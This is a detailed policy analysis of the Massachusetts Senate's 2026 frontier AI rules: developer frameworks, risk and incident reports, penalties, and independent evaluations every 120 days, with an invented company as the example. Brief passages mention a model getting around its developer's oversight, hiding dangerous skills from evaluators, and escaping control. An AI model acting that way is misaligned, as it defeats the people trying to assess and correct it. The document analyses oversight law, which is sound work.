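They want it partly because it contains money for their districts. The Senate added $5 million for a convention center and arena in Worcester and $2 million for businesses that lost trade because of World Cup security measures. Such promises are fairly easy to make because the state does not have to borrow what the bill authorizes. The Gazette reported that the bill authorizes far more than the state will borrow, and that this year's capital plan has $295.3 million for economic development. The duties on AI developers would apply whether or not the state borrowed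 anything, but state funding for evaluators would need a separate appropriation.

Being part of the economic development bill helps the evaluation clause if the negotiators keep it, because few representatives would give up projects in their own towns to defeat a rule for a handful of AI companies. A separate AI bill would be easier for opponents to defeat and would need its own time on the calendar in both chambers.

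But the clause could easily be dropped before that final vote. On some subjects, both chambers have passed something, and the negotiators can seek a compromise. The House, for example, would let any city or town give tenants the first chance to buy their building when the owner sells, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, July 6-10* (2026), while the Senate would begin with a pilot in up to five communities. The House has passed nothing on frontier AI. Senate negotiators would have to persuade the House negotiators to accept a new subject, perhaps by conceding the tax formula or two-family zoning, and they have no recorded vote to show that senators care more about the clause than about those provisions.

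The structure of the Senate's AI chapter also gives negotiators two easy compromises. They could remove what amendment 471 added and return to the committee's disclosure rules, or they could keep the yearly audit and drop the evaluation. Either way, the Senate could still claim to have regulated frontier AI. The whole bill could also fail over taxes or housing, and the AI rules would fail with it.

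### The six negotiators

On 30 July, the House rejected the Senate's version, the Senate insisted on it, and each chamber named three members to the conference committee, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's history of the bill.

The House chose Aaron Michlewitz, Carole Fiola and Michael Soter. Michlewitz chairs the House Ways and Means Committee, which wrote the draft without frontier AI rules. The trade associations' letter opposing Cusack's amendment was addressed to him. Fiola signed the June draft on behalf of the joint committee. Trade groups say that draft included a yearly audit. Soter is the only Republican of the three.

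The Senate chose Finegold, Rodrigues and Peter Durant. Finegold's January 2025 bill required a yearly outside investigation of AI developers, but the October redraft dropped it. Rodrigues led the committee that wrote the Senate's disclosure rules, which did not include an audit or an evaluation. Durant, a Republican, voted against the new formula for returning excess tax revenue. His position on amendment 471 is unknown because the Senate took no roll call on it.

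## What the Senate text makes developers disclose and report

Section 164 of the Massachusetts Senate's *Amendment S.3228* (2026), the reprint of the bill as senators passed it, contains the frontier AI rules that the six negotiators could keep, change or drop. The Ways and Means Committee's text, printed as S.3178 (Massachusetts Senate, 2026), included a special commission that would have investigated whether third-party audits were feasible and reported by 1 March 2027, but amendment 471 eliminated it.

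Apart from the outside checks, developers would have to produce five kinds of document.

| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Kept in force and reviewed at least yearly | The public, with redactions |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public, with redactions |
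| Risk report | Large frontier developers | At least every 180 days | The public, with redactions |
| Summary of internal-use assessments | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | The attorney general |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | The attorney general |

### The framework

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe in detail how the company handles eleven subjects. These include how it sets and tests the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it reviews all of this before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. It must also cover the security of unreleased model weights, incident response, and the internal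 management practices that make sure staff follow the framework.

The framework only has to address catastrophic risk. The Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation (MTF, 2026) describes it much more broadly, as a safety plan for "any risks that their models can cause."

A company's staff may use a new model on internal code and research for months before releasing it, so the framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also explain how the company assesses whether its models can automate AI research. If a model can do much of the work of building its successor, new abilities may appear faster than people can test for them.

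Companies may change their frameworks, but after a material change they must publish the new version and a justification "not less than 30 days after" the change. Read literally, this would forbid publishing sooner, so the drafters almost certainly meant "not more than." Even with that wording, a company could loosen a rule, release a model under it the next day, and publish the change weeks later.

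### The transparency report and the risk report

Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, or substantially modified version of an old one, by the time it makes the model available to outsiders. The basic report only has to give a website address, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must add the same risk summaries and account of outside evaluators' involvement that California requires, and describe what else it did to follow its framework. It can put all this in the system card or model card, the technical document that developers often publish with a model.

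The company has some control over when an update requires a new report, because its framework must explain how it decides that a model is "substantially modified." Giving outsiders access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as a release.

A single risk report must assess the catastrophic risks from every frontier model the company has released, and from any model it uses internally that is materially more capable than any it has released. For each type of catastrophic risk, the company must summarize what its models can do and how this has changed since the last report. It must also describe its main threat models (how it thinks harm could occur), connect each one to the capabilities it has observed and the safeguards it has put in place, and assess the risk that remains despite those safeguards.

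A threat model for a biological attack might start with someone who has no laboratory training, gets instructions from a chatbot and uses its advice to fix failed experiments. The company would report how well its models can help at each stage, how often its safeguards block that help, and how much danger it thinks remains.

The report must give enough evidence and reasoning for "a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion" about the level of risk, so a developer could not simply state that the risk is low. If Larkfield AI, the invented company, relied on its written virology exam, it would have to describe the exam in enough detail for readers to judge whether a score of 61 percent supported its conclusion. Some readers might notice that the exam tested only written knowledge.

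This test lets the attorney general challenge a company's reasoning in court, since a risk report without adequate evidence would violate the law. But it does not limit how much risk a company may take, so a company could satisfy the test by showing convincingly that its models pose a high risk. It is also unclear how much the "reasonable person" is supposed to know about virology or cybersecurity, and whether the test applies to the report before or after redactions.

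The company must renew the report at least every 180 days and compare each type of risk with its level in the previous report. Releasing a model does not bring the deadline forward, so a major release could come months before the next report. The report does not specifically have to cover the automation of AI research, although the outside evaluator must assess it.

### What goes to the attorney general

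A large developer must send the attorney general a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, unless the two agree on another reasonable schedule. The state could therefore learn about a powerful model well before the public does. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the attorney general must take reasonable precautions to restrict access to them.

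Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents. The report must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short, plain description of it and whether it involved internal use. As in California, developers have 15 days from discovery to report, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Ordinary reports could therefore arrive much later than in Illinois.

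Massachusetts would require reports of more kinds of security failure, however. Developers would have to report unauthorized access to a model's weights, even if the intruder copies nothing, and accidental release of the weights. The text covers misuse by customers less well. If someone used a model's advice to poison ten people, the developer would probably not have to report it, because it had not lost control of the model and the harm was far below the 50-person threshold for a catastrophic risk.

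Members of the public may report incidents too. The attorney general must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The attorney general may share developers' reports with the legislature, the governor or government agencies, but those reports are exempt from public records requests. The public would get a yearly summary that anonymizes and combines the incidents, starting no later than 1 January 2029.

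A company could meet the incident-reporting requirements by following federal rules that the attorney general had designated as at least substantially equivalent. It would still have to publish a framework and a risk report.

### False statements and redactions

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. These bans extend beyond the required documents, so they could apply to an advertisement or an executive's interview. As in Illinois, reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

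A developer may redact published documents on the same grounds as in Illinois, or to comply with other laws. It must explain its redactions in general terms and keep the full text for five years. Some redactions are sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could be dangerous. Redactions to protect trade secrets are harder to police. The chapter gives outside auditors and evaluators access to the unredacted documents, but it does not give the attorney general a blanket right to see them.

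### Employees who raise concerns

The main employee protections apply to a "covered employee," someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The committee's text used this term without defining it, and the floor amendment that the Massachusetts Senate (2026) adopted added the definition. The definition is fairly narrow, so a sales engineer who came across falsified test results would probably not qualify.

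A developer may not stop covered employees from reporting concerns, or punish them for it, if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate, but the list does not include journalists. The amendment also bars developers from discriminating against "any person" who makes a disclosure under the chapter. This might protect the sales engineer if she reported an incident through the attorney general's public channel.

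Large developers must also run an internal process that lets employees report concerns anonymously. They must send the reporting employee monthly updates on the investigation and share the concerns and responses with officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director the employee has accused.

An employee who sues must show that the protected disclosure more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. For example, if Larkfield demoted a biosecurity researcher a week after she contacted the attorney general, it could not win just by offering a plausible account of her poor performance. A court could order temporary relief during the case and award her legal fees and court costs if she won.

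### Penalties

A developer would violate the law by failing to publish or send a required document that meets the law's standards, making a forbidden statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework. The maximum penalties match those in Illinois, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general could sue for them.

The penalties are small for the companies involved. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the lowest figure at which they could apply, takes in $1 million in about 17 and a half hours and $3 million in a little over two days. A company with $50 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than 11 minutes and $3 million in about half an hour. The Senate text does not specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a report 60 days late would be one violation or 60. Unless courts counted each day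 separately, a company could easily lose more by delaying a popular model than by paying the fine.

The penalty clause also leaves gaps in who can be fined and for what. It covers only large frontier developers, though smaller ones must publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid false statements. Amendment 471 added the outside checks without changing that clause. A large developer that never hired an auditor could probably still be fined, because it must publish the audit report itself. Whether a missed evaluation could lead to a fine is less clear, since the evaluator publishes that report and the developer only has to link to it. The negotiators could settle the question by adding failure to obtain an evaluation to the list of violations.

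Nothing in the chapter lets the state stop a model's release. Developers do not need a license or approval, and the chapter does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The text cannot ensure that "catastrophic risk never occurs," although Finegold said in the Massachusetts Senate's press release that the bill would do so while fostering innovation. If a company promised in its framework not to release a model above a certain level of danger and then released one anyway, the attorney general could seek a fine, but the model could stay on the market.

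### One model, from internal use to theft

Chapter 93M would take effect on 1 July 2027, six months earlier than in the committee's version. But two other sections of the bill start the audit and evaluation requirements on 1 January 2027, before the chapter that contains them would be in force. Governor Healey could also veto the whole chapter. MAPC's *Senate Economic Development Bond Bill Summary (S.3228)* (2026), from Greater Boston's regional planning agency, notes that she can veto individual sections because this is a money bill.

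Suppose the chapter becomes law as written and Larkfield publishes a risk report on 10 January 2028. On 1 February it finishes training a frontier model called Heron, and its staff begin using it to write code and run experiments. Larkfield does not have to publish anything about Heron yet, but it must follow the parts of its framework that cover internal use.

At the end of March, Larkfield sends the attorney general its **quarterly summary**, which is not made public and includes any assessment Larkfield has made of the risks from using Heron internally.

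The next **risk report** is due by 8 July. It must cover Heron only if Heron is materially more capable than every model Larkfield has released. In that case, the public may learn of Heron 158 days after staff began using it.

Larkfield releases Heron on 5 September and publishes a **transparency report** the same day, with summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

On 2 October, Larkfield discovers that an intruder has copied Heron's weights. It must send the attorney general an **incident report** by 17 October, even though nobody has been hurt. If Larkfield learned that the intruder was about to use Heron in a life-threatening attack, it would have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority.

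Larkfield had promised in its framework that two employees would approve any access to the weights, but managers had let that rule lapse. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for this. If Larkfield had also told customers in September that the rule was working, knowing it was not, that would be another violation.

Larkfield's next **risk report** is due by 4 January 2029 and must compare each type of risk with its level in July. The theft should affect that comparison, because Larkfield cannot monitor or shut down a copy on someone else's computers. Unless someone announced the theft earlier, the public might first learn of it from the risk report, since the incident report is confidential and the attorney general's yearly account would not name the company.

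## How the independent evaluation every 120 days would work

The framework, the risk report and the quarterly summaries are a company's own account of its models. Section 3A of proposed chapter 93M, in the text the Massachusetts Senate passed, would have outsiders check that account through a compliance audit and an independent evaluation.

### Hiring an evaluator

Within 30 days of publishing each risk report, a large frontier developer would have to hire at least one third party to evaluate its frontier models. It would also have to arrange an evaluation at least every 120 days, even if it had not published a new risk report. The company would choose the evaluator without needing state approval. It could probably sign one contract covering several evaluations, since the proposal sets a deadline for hiring an evaluator but no earliest date.

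The evaluation covers more models than the risk report does. A risk report may leave out an unreleased model unless it is materially more capable than everything the developer has released. Section 3A refers simply to the developer's frontier models, so an evaluator could examine an unreleased model that the report left out.

Releasing a model does not trigger an evaluation. If a company finished and released a model the day after an evaluation ended, the public could use it for almost four months before the next evaluation was due, and another month could pass before anyone outside the company read the results. The gap matters less for a model that staff used for a long time before its release, because an evaluator may already have tested it.

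### What the evaluator must assess

The evaluator's main task is to assess each type of catastrophic risk, considering what the models can do, how someone might use them to cause harm and what safeguards the company has in place. The text uses both "type" and "category" of catastrophic risk but defines neither. The definition of catastrophic risk covers three kinds of incident, so an evaluator could write one assessment for each, or assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons separately. Separate assessments would be more informative, because a model that is good at virology may be of little use to someone trying to enrich uranium.

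The evaluator must also assess how far the models can automate AI research and development, and whether that automation increases catastrophic risk or makes the risk harder to monitor, assess or reduce. The company's risk report does not have to cover the subject, so the evaluator may have no company analysis to build on. Testing the models would answer only part of the question, because the evaluator might also want to know how much of the company's research they already do, which it could learn only from internal records.

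Finally, the evaluator must review the latest risk report and judge whether it is adequate and complete, how rigorous its method is, and whether its redactions are appropriate and material. The evaluator must also state any disagreement with the report's claims, including the level of risk it gives for each kind of catastrophe.

Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented company, calls its biological risk low based on its written virology exam, and blacks out the share of dangerous requests that its safeguards block. The evaluator reads the full version and sees that they block only 60 percent. She could report that the exam is weak evidence, that the missing figure would change a reader's opinion, and that she considers the risk higher than Larkfield does. She might still accept the redaction if publishing the figure would encourage attackers, and readers would then know that something important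 was missing but not what it was.

The text does not set a common scale for risk. One evaluator's "moderate" could be another's "low," so readers would have trouble comparing two companies unless their evaluators used similar methods. The attorney general could deal with this through regulations, which the chapter allows but does not require.

Each evaluation must also list the people who worked on it and any conflicts of interest, explain how the evaluator manages such conflicts, and describe the methods and the information reviewed. The lead evaluator must sign it. Readers could use the description of methods to see whether a finding of low risk was based on extensive testing or a brief review of the company's documents.

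### Access and security

The company must give the evaluator all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the chapter and access to its most capable frontier models. The evaluator may ask relevant questions about the models, the safeguards and the likelihood of catastrophe, and the company must give reasonable answers.

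The text does not specify what access to a model means in practice. An evaluator who could use only the ordinary version of Larkfield's chatbot would struggle to tell whether the model lacked a dangerous skill or was refusing to show it. She might need a version that does not refuse. She could argue that this was "reasonably necessary" because she has to assess both capabilities and safeguards, but Larkfield could object that such a version was too dangerous to share. The chapter has no procedure for settling that dispute quickly. It also sets no deadline for answering the evaluator's questions, so a company could take six weeks over each reply, which is about a third of a 120-day cycle.

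Companies have good reason to control access, because details of a model's weaknesses on an evaluator's laptop would be valuable to thieves. The Massachusetts proposal therefore lets a developer impose the kinds of security rules that Illinois allows for auditors, such as review on its premises, but requires the rules to be "reasonable." Illinois law doesn't have that requirement, although a company there must still give auditors the materials they need.

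If a developer obstructed an evaluator, she could say so publicly, because the report must describe the information she reviewed. This may be her best protection, since reporting that Larkfield refused to let her test a model would probably attract more attention than a mildly critical finding.

### Publication and redactions

The evaluator gives the full report to the company and must release a public version within 30 days. The company must then post a prominent link to the public version. For the yearly audit, by contrast, the company itself publishes the auditor's report.

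The public version of the evaluator's report may be redacted only on the grounds that apply to the company's own documents, but the proposal leaves unclear who makes the redactions. It refers to a clause that lets developers redact documents they publish, whereas the evaluator publishes this report. This could mean that Larkfield may black out passages before the evaluator releases the report, or that the evaluator decides, perhaps after hearing Larkfield's objections. The second reading is better for the public, since a company should not edit criticism of itself. The evaluator reviews redactions in the company's risk report, but nobody is assigned to review those in the evaluator's report.

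The attorney general would not automatically receive a full copy of the evaluation either. The company would have to send her office the redacted audit report, but the proposal has no equivalent rule for evaluations, so her staff would presumably read the public version.

### Dividing the work

Few organizations are likely to have experts in virology, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The Senate text lets a company use several evaluators, each taking a different risk or a different part of the work. Together they must cover everything section 3A requires. Each evaluator must meet the independence and qualification rules, and each report must state clearly what it covers.

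Larkfield might hire a biosecurity laboratory to test help with weapons, a security firm to test cyberattacks, and a research group to study loss of control, AI research and the risk report. This would let small specialist groups take part, but no one would have to combine their findings, and some dangers span more than one area. For instance, a model's skill at breaking into computers affects how easily it could escape its developer's control. The security firm might find that skill and the research group might find weak monitoring, without either considering them together. A company could avoid this by paying one of the evaluators to write a joint assessment.

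### Independence and payment

The same independence rules apply to auditors and evaluators. They must not depend on the developer or its affiliates financially, operationally or for management, and they must reach their conclusions free from the developer's control. Their contracts and conflict-of-interest policies must protect that freedom.

The developer may still pay for the work, at reasonable market rates, if the state has not set up another source of funding. Neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results, so Larkfield could not offer a bonus for a favorable report or withhold part of the fee after a bad one.

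Larkfield could, however, hire someone else next time. Suppose an evaluator takes in $4 million a year, $3 million of it from Larkfield. Every payment is at market rates and none depends on a result, but losing the contract would probably close the business. That looks like financial dependence in the ordinary sense. The text does not limit the share of income an evaluator can get from one client, so it is unclear how large a share would count as dependence. It also does not require companies to change evaluators periodically or explain why they dismissed one. A company that could shop around for a lenient evaluator would have a strong incentive to do so, and this seems to be the most serious weakness in the independence rules.

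A disclosure requirement reduces the problem. Before accepting any engagement, the third party must certify its independence in writing to the company and the attorney general. The certificate must list its sources of funding, its pay for the job, other current or recent work for the developer or its affiliates, and any other fact that could reasonably bear on its independence. The evaluator with $3 million from Larkfield would have to disclose where its money came from, as would one that relied on donations from Larkfield's founder, who might not count as an affiliate. But the chapter does not require the attorney general to approve the certificate or anyone to publish it.

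An evaluator who gave a false certificate would not face a fine under the chapter, whereas Finegold's original bill would have fined investigators who broke the rules. Other laws against false statements might apply, but under the Senate text itself, the main deterrent would be the risk to the evaluator's reputation.

The Illinois ban on financial interests between auditor and developer seems to rule out an auditor who owns even a few shares in the company. A Massachusetts evaluator with a small shareholding would probably have to disclose it, but it would not necessarily make her dependent on the company.

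### The attorney general's plan for evaluators

The drafters evidently expected a shortage of qualified evaluators, since they gave the attorney general the job of building up a supply. After consulting universities, nonprofit groups and industry, she must implement what the text calls an "independent evaluation ecosystem plan." It has five parts:

- developing and publishing standards for who is qualified to evaluate;
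- exploring a system of licenses for evaluators;
- providing state money or arranging pooled funding, if the legislature appropriates money for it;
- exploring whether licensed evaluators could also check models for harms smaller than a catastrophe, and reporting to two legislative committees;
- providing resources and funding for new organizations that want to become evaluators.

The attorney general must write the standards but only has to explore licensing. Without a licensing requirement, a poor evaluator could keep working for as long as companies kept hiring it. The standards may also have little force, because Section 3A does not expressly require evaluators to meet them. The section copies the Illinois rule on auditors' competence and experience but has no similar rule for evaluators. Its clause on dividing the work refers to "qualification requirements of this section," but the section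 sets none for evaluators. The attorney general could probably fix this by regulation.

Pooled funding is the most promising way to avoid having companies pay their own examiners. For example, every large developer might contribute to a fund that the state would use to pay the evaluators it assigned. The text allows pooled funding but doesn't specify who would contribute or who would choose the evaluator. If Larkfield still chose its own evaluator, the evaluator would have a reason to please Larkfield even if the money came from the fund.

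The wording could also unintentionally reduce evaluators' funding. The attorney general may arrange funding "to supplement" other sources, which suggests that developers would go on paying part of the cost. But developers may pay only "if no other source of funding has been established." Read literally, that condition could bar them from paying once the state set up even a small grant program, leaving evaluators with less money than before. The negotiators could avoid this by letting developers cover whatever the other sources did not.

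The attorney general may also publish ratings of evaluators, based on criteria such as the quality of their published reasoning, the thoroughness of their methods and their record of finding material risks or deficiencies. The ratings could also consider feedback from developers, academic reviewers and the public. Ratings would give evaluators a reason to be thorough even when their client would prefer otherwise. Developers' opinions should carry little weight, though, because a company may dislike an evaluator for doing the job well. A record of finding risks is also hard to score, since an evaluator who examines safe models will have few to find.

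### The yearly audit

The yearly auditor checks compliance with section 2 of the chapter, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, the internal-use summaries and the ban on false statements. The proposal expressly excludes the risk report from this audit, and the evaluator reviews it instead.

This division mostly makes sense, but it leaves the evaluations unchecked. Section 3A is not part of section 2, so the auditor does not have to report that a company skipped an evaluation or obstructed the evaluator. As in Illinois, the audit also leaves out incident reports and the treatment of employees. Nothing in the text forbids one firm from doing both jobs, though the firm would have to disclose the other engagement in its certificate.

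The two checks are easy to confuse. MAPC's summary, for example, mentions the yearly audit and the 180-day risk report in Rush's amendment but omits the evaluation. The table compares both checks with the Illinois audit.

| | Illinois audit | Massachusetts audit | Massachusetts evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every 120 days |
| Main question | Did the company follow its framework and the disclosure rules? | Did the company follow its framework and most disclosure rules? | How dangerous are the models, and is the risk report sound? |
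| Express right to access models | No | No | Yes, to the most capable |
| Who publishes the report | The company | The company | The evaluator |
| Financial ties | Neither party may have a financial interest in the other | No dependence on the company | No dependence on the company |
| Earliest start | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Penalty clause names failure to obtain it | Yes | No | No |

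### A year of reports and evaluations

Risk reports run on a 180-day cycle and evaluations on a 120-day cycle, so the two coincide only every 360 days. The calendar below continues the example of Larkfield, which publishes a risk report on 10 January 2028. It assumes that the previous evaluation ended that day, that the company and its evaluators use all the time they have, and that an evaluation is complete when the company receives the evaluators' report.

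| Day | Date | Deadline | Risk report the evaluator reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 January 2028 | First risk report | |
| 30 | 9 February | Engage an evaluator | |
| 120 | 9 May | First evaluation | Day 0 |
| 150 | 8 June | Public version of first evaluation | |
| 180 | 8 July | Second risk report | |
| 210 | 7 August | Engage an evaluator | |
| 240 | 6 September | Second evaluation | Day 180 |
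| 270 | 6 October | Public version of second evaluation | |
| 360 | 4 January 2029 | Third evaluation and third risk report | Day 180 again |
| 365 | 9 January 2029 | None (third evaluation still unpublished) | |

The public would wait 150 days for an outside opinion on the first risk report and 90 days for one on the second. The third evaluation would review the second report again, and Larkfield would replace that report the day the evaluation arrived. The repeat review would be partly wasted, although the evaluator would still be testing the current models. The public version of the third evaluation would be due on 3 February 2029, so the public would see only two of the year's three evaluations by day 365.

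Larkfield could improve the order by publishing its third risk report a month or two early. Cusack's matching 180-day limits would have avoided the problem but allowed longer gaps between evaluations.

The evaluations could cover a new model before the next risk report does. Suppose Larkfield finishes a model called Heron on 1 February 2028, after writing its January risk report. The first evaluator can ask for access to Heron as soon as it is one of Larkfield's most capable models. Her public report on 8 June could reveal Heron a month before it has to appear in the July risk report, unless Larkfield manages to redact the model's existence as a trade secret.

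Larkfield releases Heron on 5 September, one day before the second evaluation is due. It does not have to wait for the findings, and the public might not see them until a month after the release. On 2 October, Larkfield discovers that Heron's weights have been stolen. Four days later, the public version of the second evaluation appears. It assesses safeguards that the thief can ignore, and the evaluator has no duty to update it. The third evaluation, due on 4 January, would be the first that had to take the theft into account.

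### What "conduct" leaves unclear

The schedule depends on whether to "conduct" an evaluation at least once every 120 days means to start the tests, finish them or deliver the report. If starting were enough, Larkfield could meet the 9 May deadline by letting an evaluator begin work that morning. The 30-day limit on publication runs from delivery, but the text sets no deadline for delivery, so a slow evaluation could leave the public without a report for months while the company complied with the law.

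The phrase "once every 120 days" is also ambiguous. It could mean that evaluations must be at most 120 days apart, as most readers would assume. It could also mean one evaluation in each 120-day block, which would let Larkfield hold one on day 1 and the next on day 240, 239 days later.

The 30-day rule is similarly ambiguous. A company must "engage a third party to conduct its evaluation not more than 30 days after" each risk report. This most naturally means that the company must hire the evaluator within 30 days. If the limit applied to the evaluation instead, Larkfield's deadlines would fall on days 30, 150, 210 and 330, so it would need four evaluations in a year instead of three, each after a rushed risk report. The negotiators could remove most of this doubt by requiring a completed report to be delivered within 120 days of the previous one.

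### Start dates that do not fit together

Under amendment 471, as the Massachusetts Senate printed it, the evaluation requirement begins on 1 January 2027 or 180 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. But under the same amendment, the chapter that contains the requirement does not take effect until July 2027.

The deadlines for the first risk report and the attorney general's plan depend on when the whole act takes effect. The House bill has an emergency preamble, which would let the act take effect immediately if the preamble survives the negotiations and wins the votes it needs. Otherwise, most of the act would take effect after a 90-day wait. If the negotiations run into the new year, the January start date will pass before the act becomes law.

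Suppose Governor Healey signs the bill on 4 January 2027, the day before the term ends, and the emergency preamble is in place. A company that already qualifies must publish its first risk report by 3 July. If the 120 days run from 1 January, its first evaluation would be due by 1 May, two months before the deadline for the risk report to be reviewed. A court would probably avoid this result by holding that no duty in the chapter can begin before the chapter takes effect. If the 120 days run from 1 July instead, the first evaluation would be due by 29 October 2027, which is workable.

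The schedule would be much less workable without the emergency preamble. The act would take effect on 4 April, and the first risk report would be due by 1 October. The evaluation would still be due by 29 October, but the company would have until 31 October to hire an evaluator.

The attorney general would have a year from the act's effective date to develop her plan, until 4 January 2028 with the preamble or 4 April 2028 without it. The first evaluators could therefore finish before the state had published any standards for choosing them. Amendment 471 removed the study commission from the Massachusetts Senate print of 16 July. The commission would have first examined whether measurable indicators of risk exist and what a system of outside assessment would cost the state.

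These problems mainly affect the start. A company that first qualified in March 2028 would have 180 days to publish a risk report, and its duty to undergo evaluations would begin when that period ended. But the date a company qualifies is uncertain, because the text refers to "annual gross revenues" without saying which year. Illinois uses the previous calendar year. A fast-growing Massachusetts company might argue that it had not qualified until its accounts for the year were complete.

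Some of the errors are clearly drafting mistakes. The deadline for the first risk report cites subsection (c), which covers transparency reports, instead of subsection (c 1/2), which covers the risk report. The list of provisions that take effect in July 2027 still includes section 106, which was the AI chapter's section number in the committee's print. In the final print, according to MAPC, section 106 is about juvenile justice, and another clause gives it a different start date. The conference committee can correct these mistakes without reopening any policy question.

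### No clear fine for skipping an evaluation

The penalty clause deserves more attention from the negotiators because its list of violations omits failure to hire an evaluator or to give one proper access. The Illinois list expressly includes failure to have an audit.

The attorney general could try other ways to penalize a company for a missed evaluation. She might argue that the required link to the evaluator's report is a document the company failed to publish, but that reading is rather strained. She would have a stronger argument under the company's framework, which must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. A company that promised regular evaluations there and then skipped one would have broken its framework and could be fined. A cautious company could avoid that liability by describing its practice in vaguer terms.

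A lawyer for the company would argue, with some justification, that a court should not add a violation to a list this specific, especially when Illinois had named the equivalent failure. The chapter also gives the attorney general no express power to make a company hire an evaluator, since it mentions court orders only in its rules on retaliation against employees. As written, the duty that most distinguishes Massachusetts from Illinois would be among the hardest in the chapter to enforce.

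## OpenAI and Google object, Anthropic supports: the dispute of summer 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois audit bill before legislators passed it in May 2026, as Zimmermann noted in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026). But OpenAI wanted other states to copy Illinois, while Anthropic wanted them to require more. After the Massachusetts Senate voted for independent evaluations in July, the two companies lobbied the state's legislators on opposite sides.

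### Two plans for the states

Under OpenAI's plan, which it calls "reverse federalism," several large states would pass similar laws, companies would treat those laws as a national standard, and Congress would eventually write them into federal law. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With 'Reverse Federalism' Strategy*, which drew on a May Politico report, OpenAI had lobbied in California and New York before turning to Illinois. Anthropic was reportedly supporting a competing Illinois bill then.

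On 15 July, nine days after Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked states to agree on three requirements: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). He warned that adding more would bring "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws that regulators would struggle to enforce. He also wrote that states should leave "highly technical reviews" to federal experts. The Massachusetts Senate had not yet adopted its evaluation clause, but Representative Cusack had proposed a similar one in the House the week before.

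Anthropic wanted state laws to get stricter as models improved. Cesar Fernandez, who heads its state and local government relations, told WIRED in July that laws relying on companies' own disclosures were no longer enough for the strongest models. In June, Anthropic had argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments could not wait for Washington to act. It opposed federal preemption of state laws unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal.

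Lehane's baseline is less settled than he suggests. Only Illinois requires an independent audit, and its law was nine days old when he listed audits among the essential elements. The three states also set different deadlines for reporting incidents. Illinois raised the standard by adding an audit, and it is unclear why Massachusetts could not raise it again. Lehane's best reply is that an audit mostly compares a company's conduct with its promises, while an evaluation requires technical judgments that he thinks federal experts are better able to make.

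Under Anthropic's plan, if each state goes further than the last, companies never know when the rules will settle, and the strictest state in effect sets policy for people who cannot vote there.

The companies disagree less about outside testing itself. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, OpenAI asks Congress to require periodic technical assessments by independent organizations certified by a federal office. Anthropic's June proposal also includes independent evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

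| Proposal | OpenAI, summer 2026 | Anthropic, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly compliance audit under state law | Supports | Supports |
| Evaluation every 120 days under Massachusetts law | Opposes | Supports |
| Independent assessment of models under federal law | Supports | Supports |
| Federal power to block a dangerous release | Opposes | Supports |
| Federal preemption of state laws on frontier safety | Supports, once a comprehensive federal framework exists | Supports only if the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal |

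### What OpenAI and Google object to

OpenAI wrote to the conference committee and to Senator Finegold on 18 and 19 August, almost three weeks after the two chambers named their negotiators. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* covered the dispute in early September. A summary of that story, Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), reports that OpenAI asked Massachusetts to copy Illinois and later said it wanted independent assessments handled federally. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* quotes the letters, in which OpenAI's policy executives warned that "fragmented oversight" around the country would be an "unhappy result."

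Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, made the same argument to Ryan in an interview published on 20 August. He said inconsistency between states "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models, which might protect people against the dangers that worry legislators.

Fowler compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart. The comparison supports both complaints. A driver who had to have the engine dismantled every few months would lose the use of the car each time, and would be especially annoyed if a neighboring state wanted it done differently. But an evaluator can test one copy of a model while millions of customers use others, so the model can stay in service. The comparison better describes the burden on the company's engineers, who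 would have to prepare the model for testing and answer the evaluator's questions three times a year.

Google also opposes the clause, on the ground that no testing standards exist yet, which would leave the results and compliance uncertain.

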